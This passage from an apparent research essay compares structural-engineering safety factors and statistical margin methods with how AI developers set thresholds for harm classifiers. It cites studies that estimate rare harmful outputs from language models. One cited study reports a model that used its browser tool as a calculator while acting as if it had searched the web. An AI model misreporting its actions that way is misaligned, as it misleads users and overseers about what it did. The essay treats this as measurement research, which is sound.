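The team took its targets from the middle of this range: a β of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was added, and 1.75 with earthquake. Engineers generally agreed that common designs near these values were satisfactory. The team accepted lower targets for wind and earthquake because the simplified calculations may leave out real sources of strength, such as cladding that shares the wind load, and because the buildings did not seem to be having problems. It was not judging that people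 should accept more risk from these loads, and it left the profession to justify or remove the difference.

The third step was to choose the load factors. No fixed set reaches the target in every building, because the best factor on live load rises as live load becomes a larger part of the total. For many combinations of loads, the team calculated the strength that would give exactly the target β and the strength that a candidate set of factors would require. They looked for the set that minimized the sum of the squared differences, weighted by their own estimates of how often each combination occurs. Squaring the differences treats a design that is too weak as no worse than one that is too strong by the same amount.

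Their judgment affected the result in other ways too. The data favoured a dead-load factor of about 1.10, but the authors doubted that engineers would accept one so low and fixed it at 1.2. The best live-load factor for beams then ranged from about 1.4 for laminated timber to 2.1 for steel. They chose 1.6 for both live load and snow, and adjusted the resistance factors so that the beams would be about as strong. The main combinations were:

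- 1.2 × dead + 1.6 × live
- 1.2 × dead + 1.3 × wind + 0.5 × live
- 1.2 × dead + 1.5 × earthquake + 0.5 × live
- 0.9 × dead − 1.3 × wind, where the two oppose each other

The factor of 0.5 on live load reflects an approximation called Turkstra's rule. It assumes that the total load is greatest when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at whatever level they have at that moment. For example, a building is unlikely to be at its most crowded during the strongest wind in 50 years.

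Suppose a floor beam must carry 12 tonnes, 5 of dead load and 7 of live load. The first combination gives 1.2 × 5 + 1.6 × 7 = 17.2 tonnes. With a resistance factor of 0.85, the team's illustrative value for steel beams, the nominal strength must be at least 20.2 tonnes, or 1.69 times the load. If 10 of the 12 tonnes were dead load, the beam would need only 17.9 tonnes, or 1.49 times the load.

The team left the last step, choosing the resistance factors, to the committees for each material. SP 577 gave them charts relating φ to β, so that each committee could choose its own target without analysing loads again. For brick walls, keeping a β of 7.5 would require a φ of about 0.22, while accepting a β of 5.0 would allow a φ of 0.41. A committee can also set a higher target where failure would be worse. Pinkham and Hansell's *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings*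 describes an earlier proposal for steel with a target β of 3.0 for beams and columns and 4.5 for the connections between them. Connections had the higher target because their failure can have very serious consequences and strengthening them costs relatively little. Their target failure probability is about 400 times lower than that of the beams and columns, a difference that SP 577 calls arbitrary.

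Representative steel beams had a β between 2.1 and 3.1 under the old rules and between 2.5 and 3.0 under the new ones, although the beams under the new rules covered only one floor area. The American load standard adopted the factors in 1982, and according to NIST they remained essentially unchanged for two decades. European structural codes also use separate factors for loads and strengths. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen expected a revised set of codes by 2026.

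### The bridge code

American highway engineers followed the same procedure for a bridge code they published in 1994. According to Dennis Mertz's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a column in ASPIRE magazine, they analysed a sample of bridges designed under the previous rules and found that the average failure probability of a bridge member was about 2 in 10,000. They adopted that average as the target, which corresponds to a β of 3.5.

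The earlier designers had chosen their factors subjectively, so the target reliability reflects their judgment. Calibration made reliability more uniform across bridges, but it could not show that the average level was right. Mertz concludes that the level of safety is "still relatively subjective".

Some short bridges in service had a β of only about 1.5, or 6 failures in 100, and engineers did not consider them unsafe. People would notice if 6% of the main members in such bridges failed. A β of 1.5 is a poor forecast of how often bridges collapse, partly because it applies to a single member. When one girder begins to yield, the concrete deck can pass some of its load to the girders beside it, so the whole bridge is less likely to fail than any one girder. The calculation may also overstate the loads or understate the strengths.

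The factors also depended on old data. Nowak and Iatsko report that the original live-load statistics came from a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks, because engineers had no other reliable data. They redid the calculation with records of 34 million vehicles from 37 locations in 18 states and found that bridges designed to the existing code still had a β of about 3.5, with little variation.

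Nowak and Iatsko nevertheless recommended lower factors: 1.20 instead of 1.25 for dead load (with 1.50 for the road surface), 1.60 instead of 1.75 for live load, and a φ of 0.90 instead of 1.00 for the bending strength of steel girders. These changes nearly cancel because the lower load factors reduce the required strength while the lower φ raises it. A steel girder with a dead load of 100 and a live load of 100 needs a strength of 300 under the existing rule and about 311 under the proposed one. Across their cases, the required bending strength rose by 3% to 5%.

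Most of the reduction in the factors came from a change of method. The original team had set each load factor so that the factored load was two standard deviations above the mean, and then found the resistance factors. Nowak and Iatsko instead took both sets of factors from the design point, which lies closer to the mean load. The new traffic data also showed that the code's standard truck load is too light for short spans. The calculation still used the old statistics for strength, although newer tests suggest that materials have become more consistent and that girders are 5% to 10% stronger on average than the original team assumed.

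### Objections and replies

The developers of these methods accept that their failure probabilities are not predictions. The National Bureau of Standards report calls them "notional" and recommends using them, at best, to compare designs. The developers reply to critics that calibration needs only this comparison. Suppose the true standard deviation of the load in the worked example is 25, not 20. The part with a strength of 181 then has a true β of about 2.6, although the calculation gives 3. But if engineers found the target of 3 by analysing older parts with the same wrong figure, those parts also have a true β of about 2.6, and the new part is as safe as the old ones.

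Calibrating to past designs works only while new designs resemble them. Underestimating wind loads matters little if both designs carry mostly dead load, but it makes a lighter, more exposed new design less safe than the calculation suggests. The bridges in Sibly and Walker's study changed in this way, and a calibration based on their predecessors would also have missed the new kind of failure.

The engineer Alasdair Beal objects to removing strength just because it appears to be surplus. Beal writes that reducing safety factors is "rather like tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff". The first steps are safe, but nobody knows where the edge is. Buildings may take years to meet their full design loads, so engineers could build many thousands of them to a new standard before discovering that it is too weak. Supporters of calibration did hope to reduce surplus strength, and Pinkham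 and Hansell expected calibration to remove much of the overdesign in older codes.

SP 577 moved only slightly in that direction. Its targets matched the average of existing practice, its dead-load factor was higher than the data suggested, and it did not tell the masonry committees to lower their high β. Beal's objection applies most strongly to designs whose reliability was above average, because bringing them down to the target removes strength that may have protected against something nobody measured. Two decades without major changes to the factors is some evidence that they were adequate, but Beal's point about rare loads weakens that evidence.

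Other critics wanted a higher dead-load factor. Rosowsky, Hassan and Phani Kumar (1994), in *Calibration of Current Factors in LRFD for Steel*, reviewed a then-recent paper's criticisms of the steel factors and found that allowable stress design had been less consistent, because its relative safety varied between load combinations. They agreed that engineers might need better estimates of dead load, but thought that raising the factor arbitrarily could make designs too conservative.

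Human error is a harder objection to answer. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much emphasis on separate factors hides the main risk to the public, which is gross error in design or construction. Suppose that mistakes too large for any practical margin cause one failure per 1,000 members. Raising β from 3 to 3.5 then reduces total failures from about 2.35 to 1.23 per 1,000. No further increase can bring the total below 1, so better checking would prevent more failures. Beal (1981), in *Secondary Dead Load and the Limit State Approach*, similarly advises designers to give the whole structure some reserve strength, and to take special care over specification, supervision and maintenance where secondary loads are critical.

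Calibrators can include ordinary variation in workmanship if someone has measured it, as with the brick walls, where leaving out inspection lowered β from 7.4 to 4.7. Gross errors are too varied to include this way. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder says that a reliability analysis should in principle be able to cover every uncertainty, but acknowledges that engineers still use other methods. One is design for robustness, which aims to keep a local failure from bringing down the whole structure.

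Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. They find probabilistic analysis useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure would help, but they think too much is uncertain in most applications for it to give an objective probability of failure. SP 577 is consistent with this view in practice. It used probabilities to compare designs, took the overall level of safety from experience, and expressed the result as factors. It did not add a separate allowance for unknown dangers, so any protection against them comes from whatever surplus the older designs happened to contain.

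### What calibration requires and what AI developers have

Calibrating a code this way requires statistics on load and resistance, a record of acceptable designs, a stable population of cases and a known failure condition. AI developers have some of the statistics and, for some harms, a usable failure condition, but their record of acceptable designs is short and their population of cases is not stable.

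Developers can easily collect statistics on ordinary use, since a company that runs a chatbot can score every exchange. A calibration set gives them the mean and standard deviation of the predictor error. SP 577 often used little more than a mean and a spread, and bridge engineers used data on fewer than 10,000 trucks. But developers lack data on the largest errors, especially those that attackers search for. Engineers have a similar gap in their data on extreme loads and very weak materials, but they can compensate by comparing new designs with old ones that have lasted.

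Developers can make that comparison only for common, minor harms. For those, they could copy the engineers' method by working out the β implied by the thresholds of earlier systems that proved acceptable, then holding the next system to the average. The record is too short for rare and severe harms. The older bridges behind the target of 3.5 had carried traffic for decades, while Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. Developers cannot conclude from a few months without a known disaster that a margin against biological weapons was large enough.

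The population used for calibration also changes faster for AI than for structures. SP 577 restricts its factors to buildings and similar structures, and warns against using them for traffic on bridges or sudden loads in nuclear reactor containments. Each new AI model may be as large a change as moving from buildings to one of those uses, because it can produce different outputs and attract different attacks. Traffic on American roads also changed, but bridges designed with statistics from the 1970s still had a β close to the target 40 years later.

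Engineers know what failure is, and they can load a beam until it breaks. Developers have something comparable when people can judge an output directly, as the crowdworkers did in *Safe RLHF*, but not for capability thresholds. Nobody can calculate the reliability index β for these thresholds without a common unit for a model's dangerous ability and the strength of its safeguards.

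## How large must a margin be when the failure distribution is unknown?

The reliability index β gives a failure probability only if the designer knows the shape of the distribution. The table in the previous section is based on a normal distribution, but developers have too little data on very large errors to check whether that shape is right.

### The cost of not knowing the shape

In the running example, σ is 0.5 and the limit is 10. Suppose the developer wants an output at the cut-off to exceed the limit at most one time in 1,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the margin must be 3.09σ, or about 1.5, and the developer can accept outputs with predicted costs of up to about 8.5.

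If the developer knows only the mean and the variance, the margin has to work for every distribution that shares them. Cantelli's inequality covers this case. It states that an error at least k standard deviations above the mean has a probability of at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to the target ε gives:

k = √((1 − ε) / ε)

For a target of 1 in 1,000, k is 31.6 and the margin is 15.8. The cut-off would then be −5.8, which is below the lowest possible cost of 0, so the rule would forbid every output.

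Assumptions about the distribution's shape narrow the gap. If the distribution is single-peaked, meaning that values become steadily rarer on either side of the most common one, the bound on the failure probability falls to four-ninths of Cantelli's at margins this wide. The bound falls further if the distribution is also symmetric.

| What the developer knows about the errors | Margin for 1 in 100 | Margin for 1 in 1,000 |
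|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33σ = 1.2 | 3.09σ = 1.5 |
| Single-peaked and symmetric | 4.71σ = 2.4 | 14.9σ = 7.5 |
| Single-peaked | 6.59σ = 3.3 | 21.1σ = 10.5 |
| Mean and variance only | 9.95σ = 5.0 | 31.6σ = 15.8 |

If the allowed failure rate is 1 in 100, a developer who knows only the mean and variance can still accept outputs with predicted costs of up to 5. Lowering the rate to 1 in 1,000 widens the margin for a normal distribution by a third, but more than triples the margin from Cantelli's inequality. At that lower rate, the required margin is larger than the limit itself even if the developer also knows that the distribution has a single peak.

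Cantelli's margin is so wide because it allows for predictors that are nearly accurate in almost every case but far off in a rare one. One such predictor overestimates the harm by 0.016 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and underestimates it by 15.8 in the remaining case. Its errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the example. A cost model that scores ordinary answers well but misses one rare kind of harm would behave roughly like this. Its errors would have two peaks, so a developer who assumes a single peak is assuming that the model doesn't miss harms in this way.

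Cantelli's inequality also requires the true standard deviation. With this predictor, a calibration set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of the large errors. In that case, the developer would measure a standard deviation of zero and conclude that no margin was necessary.

### What failure-free tests prove

Developers can avoid assuming a shape for the failure distribution by fixing a margin and counting failures. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n. A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing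 a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean test would have had at most a 5% chance of happening, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

By this rule, if none of the 1,000 calibration errors exceeds the margin, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of future errors will. This also holds if the developer sets the margin at the largest calibration error, which would typically be about 1.6 for normal errors. Cantelli's inequality would require a margin of 9.1 for the same 0.3%. Data about the tail are therefore much more useful than a precise standard deviation. Conformal prediction builds on the same kind of count.

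The count is valid only if the trials resemble later use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and prompts, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Any number of extra trials with the original set-up would have missed this ability.

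### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied the arithmetic to the most demanding targets. Civil aircraft rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. This is a reasonable requirement, because even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

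If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the assessor starts with no opinion about that rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t + t₀). A system that has run without failure therefore has only an even chance of running as long again. To conclude that the median time to the first failure is a billion more hours, the assessor must first see a billion hours without one. That would take about 114,000 years with one machine, or 114 years with a thousand machines running at once.

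Littlewood and Strigini also examined the other evidence an assessor might use, and found that none of it closes the gap:

- **Debugging.** In one command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testers fixed faults, but total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later repair improves reliability less.
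- **A good development method.** If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and only if the new product really resembles the old ones.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

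Safety margins transfer poorly from structures to software. Engineers can rely on a margin in a structure because the structure responds smoothly to a stress they can identify. Software usually has neither a smooth response nor an identifiable stress, since it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when some quantity grows too large. A cost model gives developers a number that resembles stress, but they can use it that way only if dangerous outputs actually receive higher scores.

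Readers have often taken the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the main doubt was now about the tests themselves, including whether the program that checks each result is correct. AI developers who use one model to grade another's answers have the same problem. If the grader misses one harmful answer in five, tests will come back clean more often than they should, however many trials the developer runs.

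One way around the limit is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time of the first paper, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the required reliability. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 trials without a failure would be enough to support that figure.

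### Conservative Bayesian replies

Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to use other evidence without exaggerating it. They studied self-driving cars, for which a possible target is one death in 10 billion miles. Showing that cars meet this target would take 30 billion miles without a death under the 3/n rule, and Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million at the time.

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and choosing a prior for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "80% confident that the rate is below g". Zhao and colleagues then search all the priors that fit this statement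 for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

With no failures, the least favourable prior puts all the confidence θ exactly at g and all the remaining probability just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. The number of clean trials needed for a final confidence c is then approximately:

n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − g)

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and has designed the system for 1 in 100,000. If the developer is already 80% confident of having met the design goal, they need about 17,000 trials without a failure. With 90% prior confidence they need 8,300, and with 50% they need 33,000, slightly more than the 3/n rule requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the required amount of road testing feasible.

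The result then depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that cars could get it from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. These subsystems need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A language model's safeguards are mostly learned, so its developer would have to rely on the short record of earlier models. Zhao and colleagues also accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

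The data must also show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record each failure of a safety monitor but not whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. They found that these logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A developer who logs only a harm classifier's overall accuracy runs the same risk, because needless refusals and missed harms count equally against it.

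### Extrapolating from the largest errors

A failure count treats an error just inside the margin the same as an error of zero. Extreme value theory uses the near misses too. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of those values. An engineer with 50 years of wind records can fit the strongest gusts to one of these types and estimate the gust that occurs once in 500 years.

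The estimate depends on the type of tail. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 calibration errors exceed 0.64 and 10 exceed 1.16, which is what a normal distribution with σ = 0.5 would give. Two other tails also fit these two points. In an exponential tail, each tenfold drop in frequency adds the same amount to the error, here 0.52. In a power-law tail, it multiplies the error by the same factor, here 1.81. The margins are:

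| Assumed tail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Exponential | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Power law | 2.1 | 3.8 | 12.5 |

At a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the choice between a normal tail and a power law changes the margin by less than 1. At one in a million, the power-law margin would rule out every output, while the normal margin would allow predicted costs of up to 7.6. A developer can check the fit against the ten or so largest errors in the set, but those errors provide little evidence about events a thousand times rarer.

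Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model gives the harmful response when it answers the query once. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability of 0.001 is still informative about the tail.

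"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used a model to write up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, it took the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities, p. It converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. It then extended the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. A separate test forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across as many as 500,000 queries. The forecasts covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the samples.

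The forecasts of the most dangerous query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted one bell-shaped curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the rest must have been off by far more. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast that is too low leads to too narrow a margin, and this happened with 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline.

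Most of these results used a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put a more capable model to new uses. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. They didn't test this in their experiments, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude instead of three.

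### Estimating rare failures in 2026

Several groups have since tried to measure rare failures more directly, with less extrapolation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, about a tenth to a twentieth of what direct sampling needs. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

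Their results also show why the choice of queries matters so much. They had another model reword harmful questions without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of 25 rewordings. A developer who had measured only the original wording would have set far too narrow a margin. Phi-4 has the sort of discontinuity that Littlewood and Strigini described in software.

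Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory and accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries. But they used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues made.

Other methods need less computation or less access to the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on the kinds of question a model often gets wrong, and estimates error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% to within about 1% of their value. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an unsafe version of the model by sampling only from the original and periodically shifting effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful.

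Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. They divide a rare event into steps of increasing severity and multiply the probabilities of reaching each step from the one before, so four steps of 1 in 10 give 1 in 10,000. They tested this method on excessively long and repetitive answers. Because they generate the prompts artificially, they warn that the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

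In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They had the unreleased model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then repeated the count on live traffic after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and found 35.2.

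This is useful evidence on whether test queries match deployment queries. Changes in users' conversations between releases caused fairly small errors. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product, and without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5. The result applies to ordinary users of a familiar product, and Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to models with new abilities or tools. Their method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

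### Margins for weapons that nobody tests

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its laboratories use simulations, non-nuclear experiments and the records of about 1,000 earlier tests to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. In the early 2000s they adopted a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each critical stage of the explosion, designers identify a threshold, such as the energy the first stage must release to set off the second. The margin M is the distance between the expected performance and the threshold, and U is the combined uncertainty in both. M/U must be greater than 1, and designers prefer it to be well above 1.

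The ratio can be calculated without knowing the full distribution, but it depends on how the assessor defines U. In the running example, M is 1 at the original cut-off of 9. If U is one standard deviation, the ratio is 2. If U is the error that 95% of cases stay below, which is 0.82 for normal errors, the ratio is 1.2. If U is the largest of 1,000 normal errors, typically about 1.6, the ratio is 0.6 and the design fails. With U equal to one standard deviation, a ratio of 1 would allow a failure probability of 16% for normal errors and, by Cantelli's inequality, up to 50% for other distributions.

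A committee of the National Academies reviewed the method in the late 2000s and judged it sound and valuable, but found its treatment of uncertainty incomplete. The laboratories needed better ways to estimate and combine the individual uncertainties, and clearer records of the expert judgments behind them. AI developers who adopted the ratio would have the same difficulty with less evidence, because they have no comparable archive of full-scale tests for the most severe harms.

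### How much error a decision tolerates

Info-gap theory, created by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts with a chosen margin instead of deriving one from an estimate of the uncertainty. The developer then calculates how wrong the estimates could be before the margin fails to meet the target. The largest tolerable error is called the robustness of the decision.

Suppose the developer in the example still wants at most 1 failure in 1,000 and treats the errors as normal, but doubts the estimate of σ. A margin m meets the target as long as σ is no larger than m/3.09. The normal margin of 1.5 misses the target if σ is any larger than estimated. A margin of 2 still meets it if σ is up to 29% larger, and a margin of 3 if σ is up to 94% larger. If the developer instead doubts that the average error is zero, a margin of 2 allows for an average underestimate of about 0.45, and a margin of 3 allows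 for about 1.45.

By these figures, a margin of 2 would look too narrow if σ had risen by half between two earlier calibrations. The theory does not determine how much robustness is enough, so the developer still has to weigh robustness against the harmless outputs that a wider margin blocks.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, argues that it is a worst-case analysis confined to the neighbourhood of the best estimate. If that estimate is badly wrong, what happens near it matters little. Ben-Haim replies that, unlike ordinary worst-case analysis, the theory does not require knowing the worst case. Sniedovich's objection is strong for learned constraints, because the developer may be wrong about the shape of the errors as well as their spread. A margin of 3 appears to tolerate almost twice the estimated σ, but by Cantelli's inequality a predictor whose errors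 have exactly the estimated mean and σ could still exceed it as often as once in 37 cases.

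## How can a margin be set from a learned predictor's own errors?

A developer with a calibration set can also take the margin directly from the predictor's errors on it, without assuming a shape for their distribution. Engineers do something similar when they check a design formula against tests.

### Testing a strength formula

Building codes contain formulas that predict a part's strength from its dimensions and materials, and these predictions contain errors, as a cost model's do. Monti and Petrone (2016), in *Test-Based Calibration of Safety Factors for Capacity Models*, size the safety factor of such a formula in five steps:

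1. Predict the result of every test in a database and pair it with the measured strength.
2. Check that the errors follow a normal distribution, average zero and have the same spread for weak and strong parts. If not, transform the data, refit the formula or remove outliers.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the errors.
4. Choose how many standard deviations to subtract from the average prediction, given the target failure probability and the number of tests.
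5. Compare the resulting design strength with the one in the code.

They applied this to the American code's formula for the shear strength of concrete beams without shear reinforcement, using 216 tests. With unlimited tests, their target would require subtracting 2.8 standard deviations. They subtracted about 2.9 because they had to estimate the standard deviation. With only 10 tests, their method would subtract about 3.5. The code's design strength was 0.98 times the calibrated one, so the existing rule was about right.

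That result depends on which tests Monti and Petrone kept. They removed nine in which the formula was wrong by more than 75%, because such errors might come from faulty tests or measurements. But in their published data, errors that large occur only where the formula overestimated the strength, and mostly in beams more than 70 centimetres deep. Two beams 2 metres deep failed at about 400 kilonewtons, while the formula predicts about 1,000. This pattern looks more like a weakness in the formula than an error in measurement. A developer who discarded a cost model's worst errors as labelling mistakes could likewise remove the cases the margin has to cover.

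### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets a margin by sorting the errors, so it doesn't need them to be normal. The developer:

1. sets aside n cases that played no part in training the predictor, and obtains their true costs
2. calculates the predictor error for each case
3. sorts the errors from smallest to largest
4. uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest as the margin m, where the brackets mean rounding up

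For the 1,000 calibration cases in the running example, this gives:

| Target ε | Error used as the margin | Larger errors in the set | Typical margin if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 951st smallest | 49 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 991st smallest | 9 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000th smallest (the largest) | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,001st smallest (does not exist) | none | infinite |

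A set of 1,000 cases can therefore support a target of 1 in 1,000 only by using its largest error. That target requires at least 999 cases, and a target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration errors and the new error is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so it has at most 1 chance in 1,001 of being the largest. Exchangeability holds for independent cases from one unchanging source. It generally fails if the users change after calibration, or if the calibration prompts are ordinary and an attacker chose the new one to fool the predictor.

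The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With the margin set at the largest of 1,000 errors, there is a 37% chance that the true rate of larger errors is above 1 in 1,000. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this control in expectation from control with high probability, which needs a stricter threshold and usually more data. For a target of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, the developer would set the margin at the 996th smallest error instead of the 991st, which raises the typical margin from about 1.2 to 1.3. For 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 cases, as under the 3/n rule.

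The guarantee is also limited because it covers the share of all outputs whose error exceeds m, not the share among outputs that pass the check. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and only a tenth of outputs pass, up to 1% of those that pass could exceed the limit. The actual share is often much lower, because an output far below the limit stays safe even when its error exceeds m.

*ConformalGuard* compared conformal thresholds with other calibration methods for three language models that screened emails for phishing. The target was to flag at most 1% of safe emails. The conformal thresholds met this target, while the other methods exceeded it by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 3.0 points for one model. The test used emails from the same source as the calibration set and did not measure how many phishing emails the models missed.

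### What an average guarantee can hide

A margin set this way can meet its target on average and still fail for every answer on one topic. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic concerns biology, and the cost model underestimates the harm of every biology answer by 5 but makes only tiny errors on everything else. A calibration set of 1,000 cases would contain about ten biology answers. For a target of 1 in 100, the method ignores the nine largest errors, so if the set contains nine or fewer biology answers, the margin will be tiny and won't cover the error on any biology answer.

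The method also treats all errors above the margin alike. A guarantee that 99% of errors stay below 1.2 does not show whether the rest are 1.3 or 13. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) likewise points out that when decisions rely on a predictor, average coverage does not by itself limit how bad the consequences of a miss can be.

One remedy is to calibrate each kind of input separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for AI agents that call software tools, setting a separate threshold for each role in a call. These thresholds kept violations between 0.5% and 1.0% through nine stages of gradual change in the data. But each group needs its own calibration cases. A target of 1 in 1,000 for biology answers requires 999 biology cases, and collecting them would take about 100,000 cases of ordinary traffic. The developer must also know which groups to separate, so this method can't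 set a separate threshold for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### Constraint tightening

Control engineers use margins of this kind to keep machines within limits. A controller plans with a model of the machine, but the real machine drifts from the plan. Engineers therefore hold the plan to a stricter limit than the machine itself must meet, which is called constraint tightening. If the machine's state x must satisfy h(x) ≤ 0, the planned state must satisfy h(x) + m ≤ 0, where m is the margin.

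Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, used conformal prediction to set m. They simulated a vehicle that steers between round obstacles but measures its own position imprecisely. Errors within a run depend on each other, so they treated each run as a single case and recorded its largest error. From 500 runs, and allowing larger errors in 1 run in 20, they obtained an error radius of 0.0742. They enlarged the obstacles, which had a radius of 2, by this amount plus a small allowance for growth in the error between measurements. Under assumptions about the vehicle and its sensors, this guarantees that at least 95% of whole runs are safe, and the share was higher in the simulations. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's task of 1,000 actions would count as one calibration case, not 1,000.

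A margin can also invalidate the calibration used to set it, because it changes how the vehicle moves, which can change the predictor's errors. Jahanshahi and Chen's method therefore repeats the calibration until the radius stops changing. In their example, the errors did not depend on the steering, so the first radius was already right. Making a harm classifier stricter could also invalidate its calibration if users reword the requests it blocks.

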